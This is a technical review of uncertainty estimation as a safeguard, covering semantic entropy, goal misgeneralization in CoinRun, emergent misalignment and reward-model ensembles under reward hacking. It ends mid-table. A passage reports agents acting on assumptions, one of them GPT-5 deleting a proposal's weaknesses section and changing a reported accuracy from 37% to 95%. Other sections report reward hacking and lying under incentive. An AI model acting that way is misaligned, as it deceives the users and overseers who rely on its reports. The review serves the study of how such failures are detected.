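Semantic entropy has had mixed results on newer models. Phillips and colleagues tested it on trivia questions with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and it did about as well as it had in 2024. But on biomedical questions, Ministral 8B could not keep its error rate below 15% while still answering a useful share of them. When the researchers tuned the abstention threshold to a strict target, the error rate on new questions was well above that target.

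The cause was wrong answers with almost no entropy. Phillips and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer will be correct. On medical exam questions, the hardest set, the probe did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods under the same conditions on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On question answering, semantic entropy was among the weaker methods. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of an answer were to the model that generated it, scored higher on all four models and needs only one answer. A probe called SAPLMA scored higher still, but it was trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on questions from the same dataset. Probes work best under those conditions, so SAPLMA will probably score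 lower when a model is deployed on unfamiliar questions.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, reports the weakest results. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy performed about as well as guessing on several of the study's seven datasets. All the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong, depending on the dataset.

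Some of that failure seems to come from how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings (lists of numbers representing their meaning) were similar enough, rather than testing whether the answers implied each other. Two sentences that differ only in a sum of money could easily be grouped together. A related measure that used the same similarities without grouping the answers scored 0.77 on reading handwritten cheques, where semantic entropy scored 0.50, so the answers evidently differed in ways that the grouping discarded. The datasets were also small, with 30 to 200 questions each.

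| Study | Models and questions | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | An alternative in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral; five sets, averaged | 0.79 | 0.70 (P(True)) |
| Phillips and colleagues | Four models of 3–8 billion parameters; trivia | 0.75–0.88 | 0.75–0.89 (probe) |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen3; eight question-answering sets, averaged | 0.59–0.66 | 0.74–0.81 (SAPLMA probe) |
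| Pawar and colleagues | GPT-5.4; seven sets | 0.48–0.62 | 0.56–0.81 (token probabilities) |

The rows differ in questions, number of samples and grouping method, so they don't establish a steady decline. No clear successor has emerged either. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 methods that need only a model's outputs, on models including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, and found that none was consistently best. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found semantic entropy among the most consistently strong methods for models that answer questions about audio.

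Most of these tests use short, separate answers. In longer text, an early mistake can become a premise for what follows, and the model can then continue from it with little variation. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Fabrications that directly followed another fabrication were almost four times as common as those that began a run, but their semantic entropy was about 30% lower.

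False information from outside the model can have a similar effect. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) found in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* that misleading context often led models to give wrong answers confidently. Both findings are a concern for AI agents, which build on their own earlier output and on retrieved documents during long tasks.

### When every sample means the same thing

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with preference training, which makes it more likely to give the kind of answer that people or other models prefer when comparing pairs. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, March 2026) reports that this can remove the variation among answers that sampling methods rely on, an effect Liu calls response homogenization.

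Liu asked Qwen3-14B each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, ten times. On 40% to 79% of the questions, depending on how Liu grouped the answers, all ten answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero on those questions whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and its AUROC is 0.5. The model's uncertainty over individual words still did slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60.

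To look for the cause, Liu compared versions of the same model on 200 of the questions. The version without instruction or preference training gave a single meaning on 1% of them, and the finished version did so on 28.5%. For another model, Zephyr, Liu could test each stage of training separately. The rate was zero at the start, 1.5% after training on example answers, and 4% after preference training.

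The size of the effect varies widely. Three other finished models gave a single meaning on only 0.5% to 5.5% of questions, so the training recipe matters. Answer length also matters. In a test on 50 questions, raising the answer limit from 40 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut Qwen3-14B's rate from 32% to 8%.

The highest figures also depend on grouping answers by word overlap or embeddings. When Liu grouped them by whether they implied each other, as Farquhar and colleagues did, only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions had answers that all fell into one group. Semantic entropy still scored about 0.51 on those 200 questions, so homogenization can't fully explain the result. Liu found that the entailment models often split paraphrases into separate groups, which would add noise to the score. Popular misconceptions may also produce errors that have little to do with disagreement.

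Good training should make a model's right answers more consistent, but it can also make its wrong answers consistent. Liu advises developers to measure how often their own model's repeated answers to a question all mean the same thing before they rely on a sampling method. They don't need to know the correct answers to measure this.

Liu's experiments concern facts, but the mechanism might extend to goals. If preference training instilled an unintended goal, it could also remove the variation in behaviour that would have revealed it.

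### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model itself to decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training and testing encourage guessing instead. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can't lower the score, and a model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. The paper proposes changing how the main existing benchmarks award points, because extra tests for hallucination would have little influence while the leaderboards still rewarded guesses.

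When wrong answers are penalized, abstaining can score better than guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and abstaining earns zero. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of p − 3(1 − p) points, which is positive only when p is above 75%. Developers can raise this threshold by increasing the penalty.

Training that improves models in other ways doesn't necessarily make them better at abstaining. In 2025, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues introduced AbstentionBench, a benchmark that includes questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. They found that larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones, and that fine-tuning models for reasoning made them worse at it.

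Which questions a model learns to decline depends on how its trainers choose the examples. Tjandra, Razzak, Gal and colleagues chose them using semantic entropy in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024). Their method needs no answer key, but a false answer that the model repeats every time has low entropy, so the training treats it as one to keep. Trainers who have an answer key can mark these consistent errors too, and the model may learn to decline similar questions. For a wrong goal, the equivalent of an answer key is a record of which actions the designers did not intend, and developers who had one could train against those actions directly.

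Penalties for wrong answers also rely on a model's confidence behaving like a probability. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that it often doesn't, even in models that seem well calibrated. A model should be at least as confident that a bridge opened in the 1930s as that it opened in 1931, because the second claim implies the first. In their tests, models gave the implied claim the lower confidence 31% of the time, and common methods of improving calibration did not fix this.

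A perfectly coherent model can still assign a high probability to a false answer. If it gives a wrong answer a 95% chance of being right, the expected gain from answering under the three-point penalty is 0.8 points by that estimate, so abstaining looks worse.

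## Testing whether uncertainty rises when the goal is wrong

Question answering can show how unsure a model is of a fact, but a wrong goal appears in what a system does over many steps. Two studies measured agents' uncertainty in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, runs and jumps past obstacles, and wins by touching a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make thousands and control how the test levels differ from the training levels. In one study, agents fell into lava on the way to the coin. In the other, the researchers moved the coin and the agent ran past it.

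### Predicting a fall into lava

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues trained agents on a few levels and counted how often they failed catastrophically on new ones. The paper came from OATML and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Yarin Gal co-wrote it.

The first experiments used small maps of 25 squares, each with one goal and one square of lava. Stepping into the lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time counted as an acceptable failure. Agents that performed perfectly on their training maps could still walk into lava on new ones, and standard agents still did this after training on 1,000 maps. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained agents significantly reduced catastrophes. So did adding a classifier that blocked moves it predicted to be catastrophic, but with the classifier,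 agents trained on more than 100 maps reached the goal less often, possibly because it also blocked safe moves.

The researchers also tested these ideas in CoinRun, training groups of five agents on 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Neither a majority vote among the five agents nor an average of their preferences significantly reduced the number of falls. Kenton and colleagues suspected that timing was the reason. Harm follows a bad move immediately on the small maps, but a CoinRun agent lands in lava several steps after it jumps and can't save itself in mid-air.

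They then tested whether the five agents could at least raise an alarm. Each agent has a value function, which estimates how much reward it will collect from the current moment onwards. The alarm combines the five estimates into one number:

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation (how widely they spread around the mean), and α and β are weights that the researchers choose. The system predicts a catastrophe when U passes a threshold. With invented estimates on a scale from −5 (lava) to +5 (coin), and with α = −1 so that low expected reward raises the alarm, the rule works like this:

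| Moment | Five value estimates | μ | σ | U with β = 0 | U with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running on flat ground | 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.1 | −4.0 | −3.9 |
| Jumping towards a wide gap | 4.5, 4.0, 3.5, −3.0, −4.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 | −1.0 | 2.7 |
| Falling towards the lava | −4.0, −4.2, −3.8, −4.1, −3.9 | −4.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

With a threshold of zero, an alarm based on the mean alone goes off only during the fall. If the alarm also uses the spread, it goes off at the jump, when the agents disagree about how the jump will end.

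On 1,000 test levels, the mean and spread (σ) together predicted a catastrophe one step ahead better than the mean alone for agents trained on 10 levels. Adding the spread helped less with a ten-step window or with agents trained on more levels.

One step is little warning, because an agent one step from the lava is probably already in the air, where no action will help. The researchers imagined a human intervening but did not test it. The effect was weaker after more training, as one would expect of epistemic uncertainty. This suggests that the signal will be weakest in the well-trained agents that developers are most likely to deploy.

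Falling into lava is a reliability failure, since it had cost the agents reward throughout their training.

### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a game-playing agent that learned the wrong goal. During training, the coin it was meant to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so running right earned exactly the same rewards as getting the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

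In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help when it was uncertain. They trained one agent with the coin in its usual place and tested it with the coin moved. A second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, stood in for a human supervisor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the second chose its action for one step. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and every other outcome earned nothing.

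At every step, the agent's network gives each possible action a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The agent then draws an action at random according to the probabilities. Trinh and colleagues tried five ways of reading uncertainty from this process. The agent asked for help when:

- the probability of its most probable action was below a threshold
- the highest logit was below a threshold
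- the probability of the action it had drawn was below a threshold
- the logit of that action was below a threshold
- the entropy of the whole set of probabilities was above a threshold

They set the thresholds from the agent's scores on its training levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, led to requests on about 20% of steps. This let them compare methods at equal request rates. They ran each method on 1,000 levels, each generated from a random seed.

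The agent collected more coins with each of the five uncertainty measures than it did without help, even when it asked rarely. None of the measures did significantly better than the others. But when the researchers examined individual runs, they found that the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it reached the coin in the middle of the level.

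The agent had already passed the coin when it reached the wall. In a game it may still be able to turn back, but a delivery robot that behaved this way would call the depot only after leaving the parcel at the wrong address.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have registered that there was no coin at the wall and that the level was not ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that the agent had little or no experience of standing at the wall with the game still running, because touching the coin ended the level in training. Either way, the agent was unsure what to do after it reached the wrong goal, but it showed little doubt about going there.

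### Asking at random did better

The researchers next looked for uncertainty in what the agent saw instead of in its choice of action. They used an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to pack the training observations into the smallest possible sphere and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. An observation with the coin in an unfamiliar place should therefore score high. One version of the detector used the game images and another used the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. The activation version led to clearly more collected coins than the five action-based measures, while the image version barely improved on them.

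A baseline policy ignored uncertainty and asked for help with a fixed probability at every step. It did significantly better than all five action-based measures and about as well as the anomaly detectors.

Asking for help at random is hard to beat because at least one request is likely to come before the agent makes its mistake. Suppose the agent takes 30 steps to reach the coin and asks for help on 5% of steps at random. The chance of at least one request before the coin is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If an uncertainty measure triggers requests just as often, but only at the wall, the supervisor has no chance to act before the mistake. Trinh and colleagues suspected that random asking did well for this reason, since its requests come throughout the level.

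Handing some steps to a competent supervisor will usually raise the score, whatever prompts the handover. Using the five measures therefore beat having no help, but it did worse than asking for help at random because the measures triggered requests at the wrong times.

### Whether the agent represented the coin

To find out how well a better-timed request could do, the researchers trained two "skylines" directly on levels with moved coins. These were policies that decided, at every step, whether to use the agent's action or the supervisor's. Developers could not use them as safeguards, because in practice nobody has the deployment situations in advance. One skyline saw the game image. The other saw only the agent's internal activations. Both far outperformed random asking, but they asked for help at different times:

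| What the skyline saw | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The skyline that received the image asked for help when the coin appeared. The other skyline tended to ask near ledges, wherever the coin was. Asking near ledges worked well because the coin was often on a ledge and the supervisor knew where to jump.

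Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations do not represent the coin. During training, the agent could earn full reward by running right, without distinguishing the coin from the background. If the activations do not represent the coin, no uncertainty measure that depends on them can respond when the coin moves.

Langosco and colleagues had found something similar when they compared their own agent's value estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

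This evidence doesn't quite prove that the coin is missing from the activations. The second skyline may have learned from ledges because they were easier to learn from than a faint trace of the coin. Langosco and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image most affected the value estimate, and the coin appeared on the maps, though the wall was at least as prominent. It seems safer to say that the coin had too little influence to change the agent's decisions. Training a probe to detect from the activations whether a coin was on the screen would show more directly whether they contain that information.

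If the diagnosis is right, correcting the agent's overconfidence would not be enough, because a posterior covers only the hypotheses that a model can express. An agent that doesn't represent coins can be unsure about other things, such as which way to jump, but it can't be 60% confident that the goal is the wall and 40% confident that it is the coin.

### What an ensemble might have shown

It is tempting to read the two CoinRun studies together as showing that uncertainty catches reliability failures and misses wrong goals. They differ in too many ways to be a controlled comparison:

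| | Kenton and colleagues | Trinh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed at test time | New levels, with the coin still on the right | The coin's position |
| Failure | The agent falls into lava | The agent runs past the coin |
| Source of the uncertainty score | Value estimates from five agents | Action probabilities or observations from one agent |
| What the researchers measured | How well the score predicts a fall | Coins collected when a supervisor helps |
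| Simple baseline | An agent with random values and random actions | Asking for help at random |

The third row matters most. Trinh and colleagues used only one agent, so they could not measure whether the agents in an ensemble would have disagreed when the coin was moved.

The 2022 experiments give some reason to doubt that uncertainty rises when the goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained agents from several random starting points, and the wrong goal appeared consistently. An ensemble of such agents would probably all run past the coin, so the ensemble would show little uncertainty despite the error.

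The alarm rule from the lava study could even make things worse. If the value estimates rise towards the end of the level, their mean would lower U when α is negative, just as the agent left the coin behind. For U to rise, the spread would have to outweigh this effect, which it could do only if the agents valued the coin differently.

There is one hint that they might disagree somewhere. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. Every time the agent reached the wall, in 114 runs, it kept going right, even though its value estimates were highest just before the wall. The part of the agent that chose actions had learned "go right", and the part that estimated value had learned something closer to "reach the wall". So the same training had produced two different wrong goals in one agent. These goals conflict at the wall, but both lead the agent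 past the coin.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that a training environment which leaves two substantially different goals open may lead to goal misgeneralization. The result does not guarantee misgeneralization, so some training runs could still produce the intended goal. An ensemble is useful to the extent that its members differ in whether they learned that goal.

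A few examples can remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to find the coin anywhere if training placed it anywhere in the last 20% of the level. Other tasks need more varied examples. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

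Training can also make better use of rare examples. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents trained to minimize their worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret on levels where that goal conflicts with the intended one, even if those levels are rare. The paper proves that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization in its setting, whereas approximately maximizing the average score does not. In grid worlds, regret-based training was more robust than training on randomly sampled levels, but it did not always find the ideal policy.

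The members of an ensemble may all agree on the wrong goal when the training data contain no moved coins, and they should agree on the right one when the data contain plenty. Disagreement is probably greatest in between, when the data contain just enough counterexamples for some members to learn from. Developers who already know that the coin's position matters can vary it, so an ensemble would be worth training if it exposed a coincidence that nobody had noticed. The CoinRun experiments do not test whether ensembles can do this.

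Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, took a different route and forced the alternatives apart. Their algorithm collected images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any information about rewards, and produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. One matched reaching the right-hand end and the other matched getting the coin. A person then looked at an image representing each and picked the correct one. After some further practice with the chosen hypothesis, the agent was much better at finding the coin:

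| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple script that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Agent that pursues both hypotheses equally | 65.4% |
| Agent after a person chose the hypothesis | 71.7% |

The first row is a useful warning that an agent can collect more than half the coins just by running into them. The algorithm is also proprietary, its developers ran the test, and the standard agent had no practice on levels with moved coins. Even so, the person answered the right question. In the delivery robot example, this would be like choosing between two addresses rather than two turnings at a junction. The method could generate that question only because its data already included levels where the two goals called for different actions.

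### A wider benchmark, with a different kind of change

Trinh and colleagues' result might have been specific to one game. The same group later built a broader test, described in *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). YRC stands for "yield and request control". A novice agent masters a set of training tasks alone, then faces unfamiliar tasks with an expert available. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or the expert acts. Its developers can't use the expert or the unfamiliar tasks while they build it.

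The benchmark penalizes asking for help and averages performance over a range of penalties. At the highest penalty, a novice that hands over every step scores about zero, so constantly asking for help is not a solution.

This makes it hard to choose a threshold, since the developers have no examples of the novice failing. The researchers simulate the situation by training a deliberately weaker version of the novice and letting the original novice play the expert. They then choose the threshold that works best for this pair on the training tasks. In most environments, this worked almost as well as choosing the threshold on the real test, but CoinRun was one of the exceptions.

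An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), reports results for 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. Even the most successful methods came first in only three environments. Asking at random, at a frequency tuned in the simulation, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

The earlier finding about internal activations also held up. When the researchers trained coordination policies directly on the test tasks, those that saw the raw observations did better than those that relied only on the novice's internal features or outputs in 15 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to do a task by itself does not acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract.

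Some results were encouraging. In a grid world where the agent has to get past lava, simple threshold methods performed nearly as well as the policies trained on the test itself. The researchers attribute this to a clear separation between confident moves and uncertain ones at the edge of the lava.

But YRC-Bench mostly changes how hard the task is. The test versions have larger grids, harder levels, or objects with new shapes and colours. Its version of CoinRun uses harder levels but doesn't move the coin. A novice that fails these tests has generally met something beyond its skill, as in the lava study. The benchmark provides good evidence that recognizing one's own limits is difficult even when the goal is right, and that random asking is a serious competitor, but much less evidence about wrong goals.

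### Uncertainty in misaligned language models

Language models offer another way to run the experiment, because researchers can deliberately make them misaligned. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in a broad range of situations. *What do Uncertainty Lens tell about Emergent Misalignment?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measured whether models became more uncertain after this training.

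The misaligned models were significantly more uncertain, but a control model fine-tuned on benign examples was similarly uncertain. A monitor that flagged models for high uncertainty would therefore have flagged the harmless one too. The researchers conclude that the amount of uncertainty has more to do with the change of subject matter than with alignment.

The misaligned models did differ in how their uncertainty was arranged. At each token, a model has a certain entropy over what to write next. Lag-1 autocorrelation measures how far a token with above-average entropy tends to follow another with above-average entropy. Two invented sequences of eight tokens show the difference:

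| Entropy at each token | Average | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.88 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

Uncertainty in emergently misaligned models was more autocorrelated, meaning it came in longer stretches. The paper interprets this as uncertainty about whether to behave well or badly, which would affect whole passages, rather than about which of two wordings to use for the same thing.

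This is the most promising result here for using uncertainty to reveal misalignment. But other things, such as an unfamiliar topic, could also make a whole passage uncertain, and the benign control rules out only some of them. If the pattern comes from a model that wavers between good and bad behaviour, a model that has settled on bad behaviour might not show it.

*Just Do It!?* (2025) describes computer-use agents that act on assumptions when their instructions are ambiguous, instead of asking the user. In one example, GPT-4.1 had to share notes with someone the user apparently knew only slightly, and it left the sharing setting at the default, "Full Access". In another, GPT-5 had to ensure that a proposal was accepted, so it deleted the section on weaknesses and changed a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. Asking the user a question could have prevented either outcome. The examples don't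 show how uncertain the agents were, so either agent might have had high measured uncertainty and gone ahead anyway.

One could also ask a model how sure it is, but then its honesty matters as well as its accuracy. The MASK benchmark (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) measures the two separately. The model first answers a question under neutral conditions, and this answer is treated as its belief. It then answers in a setting that gives it a reason to say something else, such as playing a publicist. A second answer that contradicts the first counts as a lie, even if the first was mistaken. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

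A system can misstate its confidence just as it can misstate a fact. Ordinary calibration tests would probably miss this, because their questions usually give a model no incentive to mislead anyone.

### How to run the test

The experiments so far suggest that a better test would first need to vary only the goal cue. In CoinRun, this means generating each level twice with the same ground, monsters and lava, and moving only the coin. Any difference in uncertainty between the two versions must then come from the coin's position.

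Even this leaves one ambiguity, which the benign control in the ICML paper illustrates. Moving the coin makes the picture unfamiliar as well as making the learned goal wrong. A third version of each level should therefore contain an equally conspicuous change that has no bearing on the goal, such as a moved decoration. Suppose two uncertainty measures produced these results, with each number showing how many of 100 levels led to a request before the agent reached the coin:

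| | Nothing moved | Decoration moved | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 5 | 6 | 40 |
| Measure B | 5 | 38 | 40 |

Without the middle column, the two measures would look almost equally good. Measure A responds to the change that matters for the goal, whereas Measure B responds to anything new. In a varied environment, a system using Measure B would soon make more requests than the people receiving them would tolerate.

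The second requirement is **a baseline that asks for help at random**, as often as the method under test. Random asking may do well because some requests come early, so another baseline should make the same number of requests at fixed points early in the level. A measure that beats random asking but not this schedule reflects when help is generally useful, and may contain no information about the goal.

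The test should also cover several separately trained agents and an ensemble of them, because testing one agent on even a thousand levels reveals little about how often the training method produces agents like it. Researchers should measure the ensemble's disagreement when the two goals first require different actions. They could repeat this with the coin moved in 0%, 1%, 2% and 5% of training levels, to see whether disagreement ever appears before there are enough of these levels to fix the problem.

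Finally, researchers should **record whether each request comes before the harm** and leaves enough time to act. They have to decide in advance when a request is too late. For the lava, that is when the agent jumps, not when it lands. For the moved coin, it could be the step when the agent runs past it. For an agent that has invented an accuracy of 95%, it is when the agent sends the proposal.

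## Testing the estimate under optimization

In the CoinRun tests, nothing steered the agent towards situations where its uncertainty estimate would fail. Developers often create such pressure unintentionally when they score a model's outputs and search or train for high scores. If they include an uncertainty estimate in the score as a safeguard, the estimate has to be accurate on the outputs selected for their high scores.

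### How search finds a score's errors

In best-of-n sampling, the simplest kind of search, a model writes n replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. For a randomly chosen reply, the score is right on average. But the reward model overrates the top-scoring reply out of 10 by about 1.1 points on average, and the top-scoring reply out of 100 by about 1.8. This happens because both high quality and a large positive error raise a reply's score, and most winning replies have some of each.

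The winner's true quality rises just as much in this example, so the search is still worthwhile. The outcome is worse if a few errors are far larger than any difference in quality, or if training leads the model to write replies unlike those the reward model learned from. The score can then keep rising while true quality levels off and falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it is a form of reward hacking.

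Reinforcement learning can optimize the score more strongly than best-of-n sampling, because it changes the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. Developers usually penalize the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved.

An ensemble of reward models looks like a more direct defence, but it works only if the models have different faults. A reply that exploits a fault in one of five models may then not get a high score from the other four, and a penalty for disagreement would lower the reply's overall score.

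### The limit on disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that an ensemble's scores cannot by themselves reveal an error that all the members share. The proof is short. Leaving aside fixed offsets, which can't change which reply has the highest average, the score that judge j gives a reply is

rⱼ = q + eⱼ

where q is the reply's true quality and eⱼ is the judge's error. Now choose any number h for each reply, add it to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

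(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ = rⱼ

If five judges all give a reply 7 out of 10, its quality may be 7, or it may be 3, with every judge overrating it by 4 points. This error can differ from reply to reply, so the highest-scoring reply may not be the best. Variance, mutual information and every other measure calculated from the scores alone are the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires either an outside measurement of quality or an assumption about the errors.

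Afrin and Shihab also worked out how disagreement relates to the error that matters, which is the error in the judges' average score. Split each judge's error into a shared part c and an individual part uⱼ, all independent of one another. For J judges,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. With five judges:

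| Panel | Shared variance | Individual variance | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges make separate mistakes | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Judges make mostly the same mistakes | 1 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 0.04 |

The judges who make the same mistakes disagree one-twentieth as much, yet the error variance of their average is five times as large. A developer who preferred the panel with less disagreement would choose the less accurate one. Increasing each panel to 100 judges lowers the error variance to 0.01 for the panel with separate mistakes but leaves it at about 1 for the other.

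Search then magnifies whatever error is left in the average. The winner's overstatement can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates. If large errors are at least as rare as on a bell curve with variance v, the expected largest error is at most (log K)/t + tv/2 for any positive t, where log is the natural logarithm. Choosing the best t gives the bound √(2v log K):

| Candidates (K) | Bound for the panel with separate mistakes (v = 0.2) | Bound for the panel with shared mistakes (v = 1.01) |
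|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 1.36 | 3.05 |
| 10,000 | 1.92 | 4.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.35 | 5.28 |

The bound grows slowly but without limit. Squaring the number of candidates raises it by about 41%. But if the errors follow bell curves, as in this model, the judges' expected disagreement about the winner stays at 0.8 or 0.04 whether the search covers ten replies or a million, because the differences between the judges are independent of the error in their mean.

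These upper limits apply to a search in which the spread of the errors stays the same. Training can change that spread by moving the model towards replies that the judges assess less accurately, and Afrin and Shihab's guarantee doesn't cover that case.

### What a penalty can catch

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining scores from several reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Some invented scores show how the rules differ:

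| Reply | Scores from five reward models | True quality | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| B | 10, 10, 9, 2, 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the model has written only A and B, the mean picks B and the two cautious rules correctly pick A. If it has also written C, all three rules pick C.

A penalty for disagreement therefore helps when overrating and disagreement are correlated, such as when a few members greatly overrate a reply. In the bell-curve model above they are unrelated, so the penalty would only add noise.

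Caution does address some errors caused by sparse data. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes a dataset with many comparisons involving a good option and only one involving a bad option. If the good option is better by one point on the usual preference scale, the bad one still wins a given comparison 27% of the time. When the bad option wins its only comparison, several standard training methods give it far too much weight. The paper proves that keeping the trained model close to its starting point doesn't reliably prevent this. Pessimism, which means treating poorly covered options as worse than they look, does help. The uncertainty here is epistemic in the ordinary sense, and a few more comparisons with the bad option would correct the mistake.

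### What happened when researchers tried ensembles

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement tracks error before anyone optimizes against it. They built ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Every member started from the same pretrained language model, with a new random final layer and its own random weighting of the data. They used the members' disagreement to select 4,096 comparisons for training, on the theory that the most disputed ones would teach the ensemble most, but this worked no better than selecting at random.

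To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a model whose probabilities they knew exactly, so that they could measure the error in each prediction. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so an ordinary calibration test wouldn't have shown that disagreement was a poor guide to error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

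Coste and colleagues got much better results. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label pairs of replies. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. They then trained five smaller reward models, identical except for their random seeds, and optimized a language model against them.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies per prompt, both cautious rules avoided overoptimization. Final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and a small KL penalty removed the rest without noticeably lowering quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality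 considerably.

Disagreement between the reward models was informative in this experiment. When the researchers trained on the mean score with clean labels, the variance between the models almost tripled. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times under the mean score, but only about 20% when the score included a variance penalty. Low variance after training with the penalty is still weak evidence of real improvement, because the training reduced it directly. The evidence of real improvement came from the large reward model, which was not used in the optimization.

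That model had also produced the labels, so any bias it had, such as one towards long replies, counted as true quality. The experiment therefore could not show whether an ensemble protects against biased labels.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for faults that reward models share, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on data like their training data. Their scores diverged on the outputs of optimized models, especially if the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate outputs that the others scored highly.

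The researchers used best-of-n sampling on summaries of Reddit posts and had a larger reward model compare the winners with summaries from the model before optimization:

| What ranked the summaries | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
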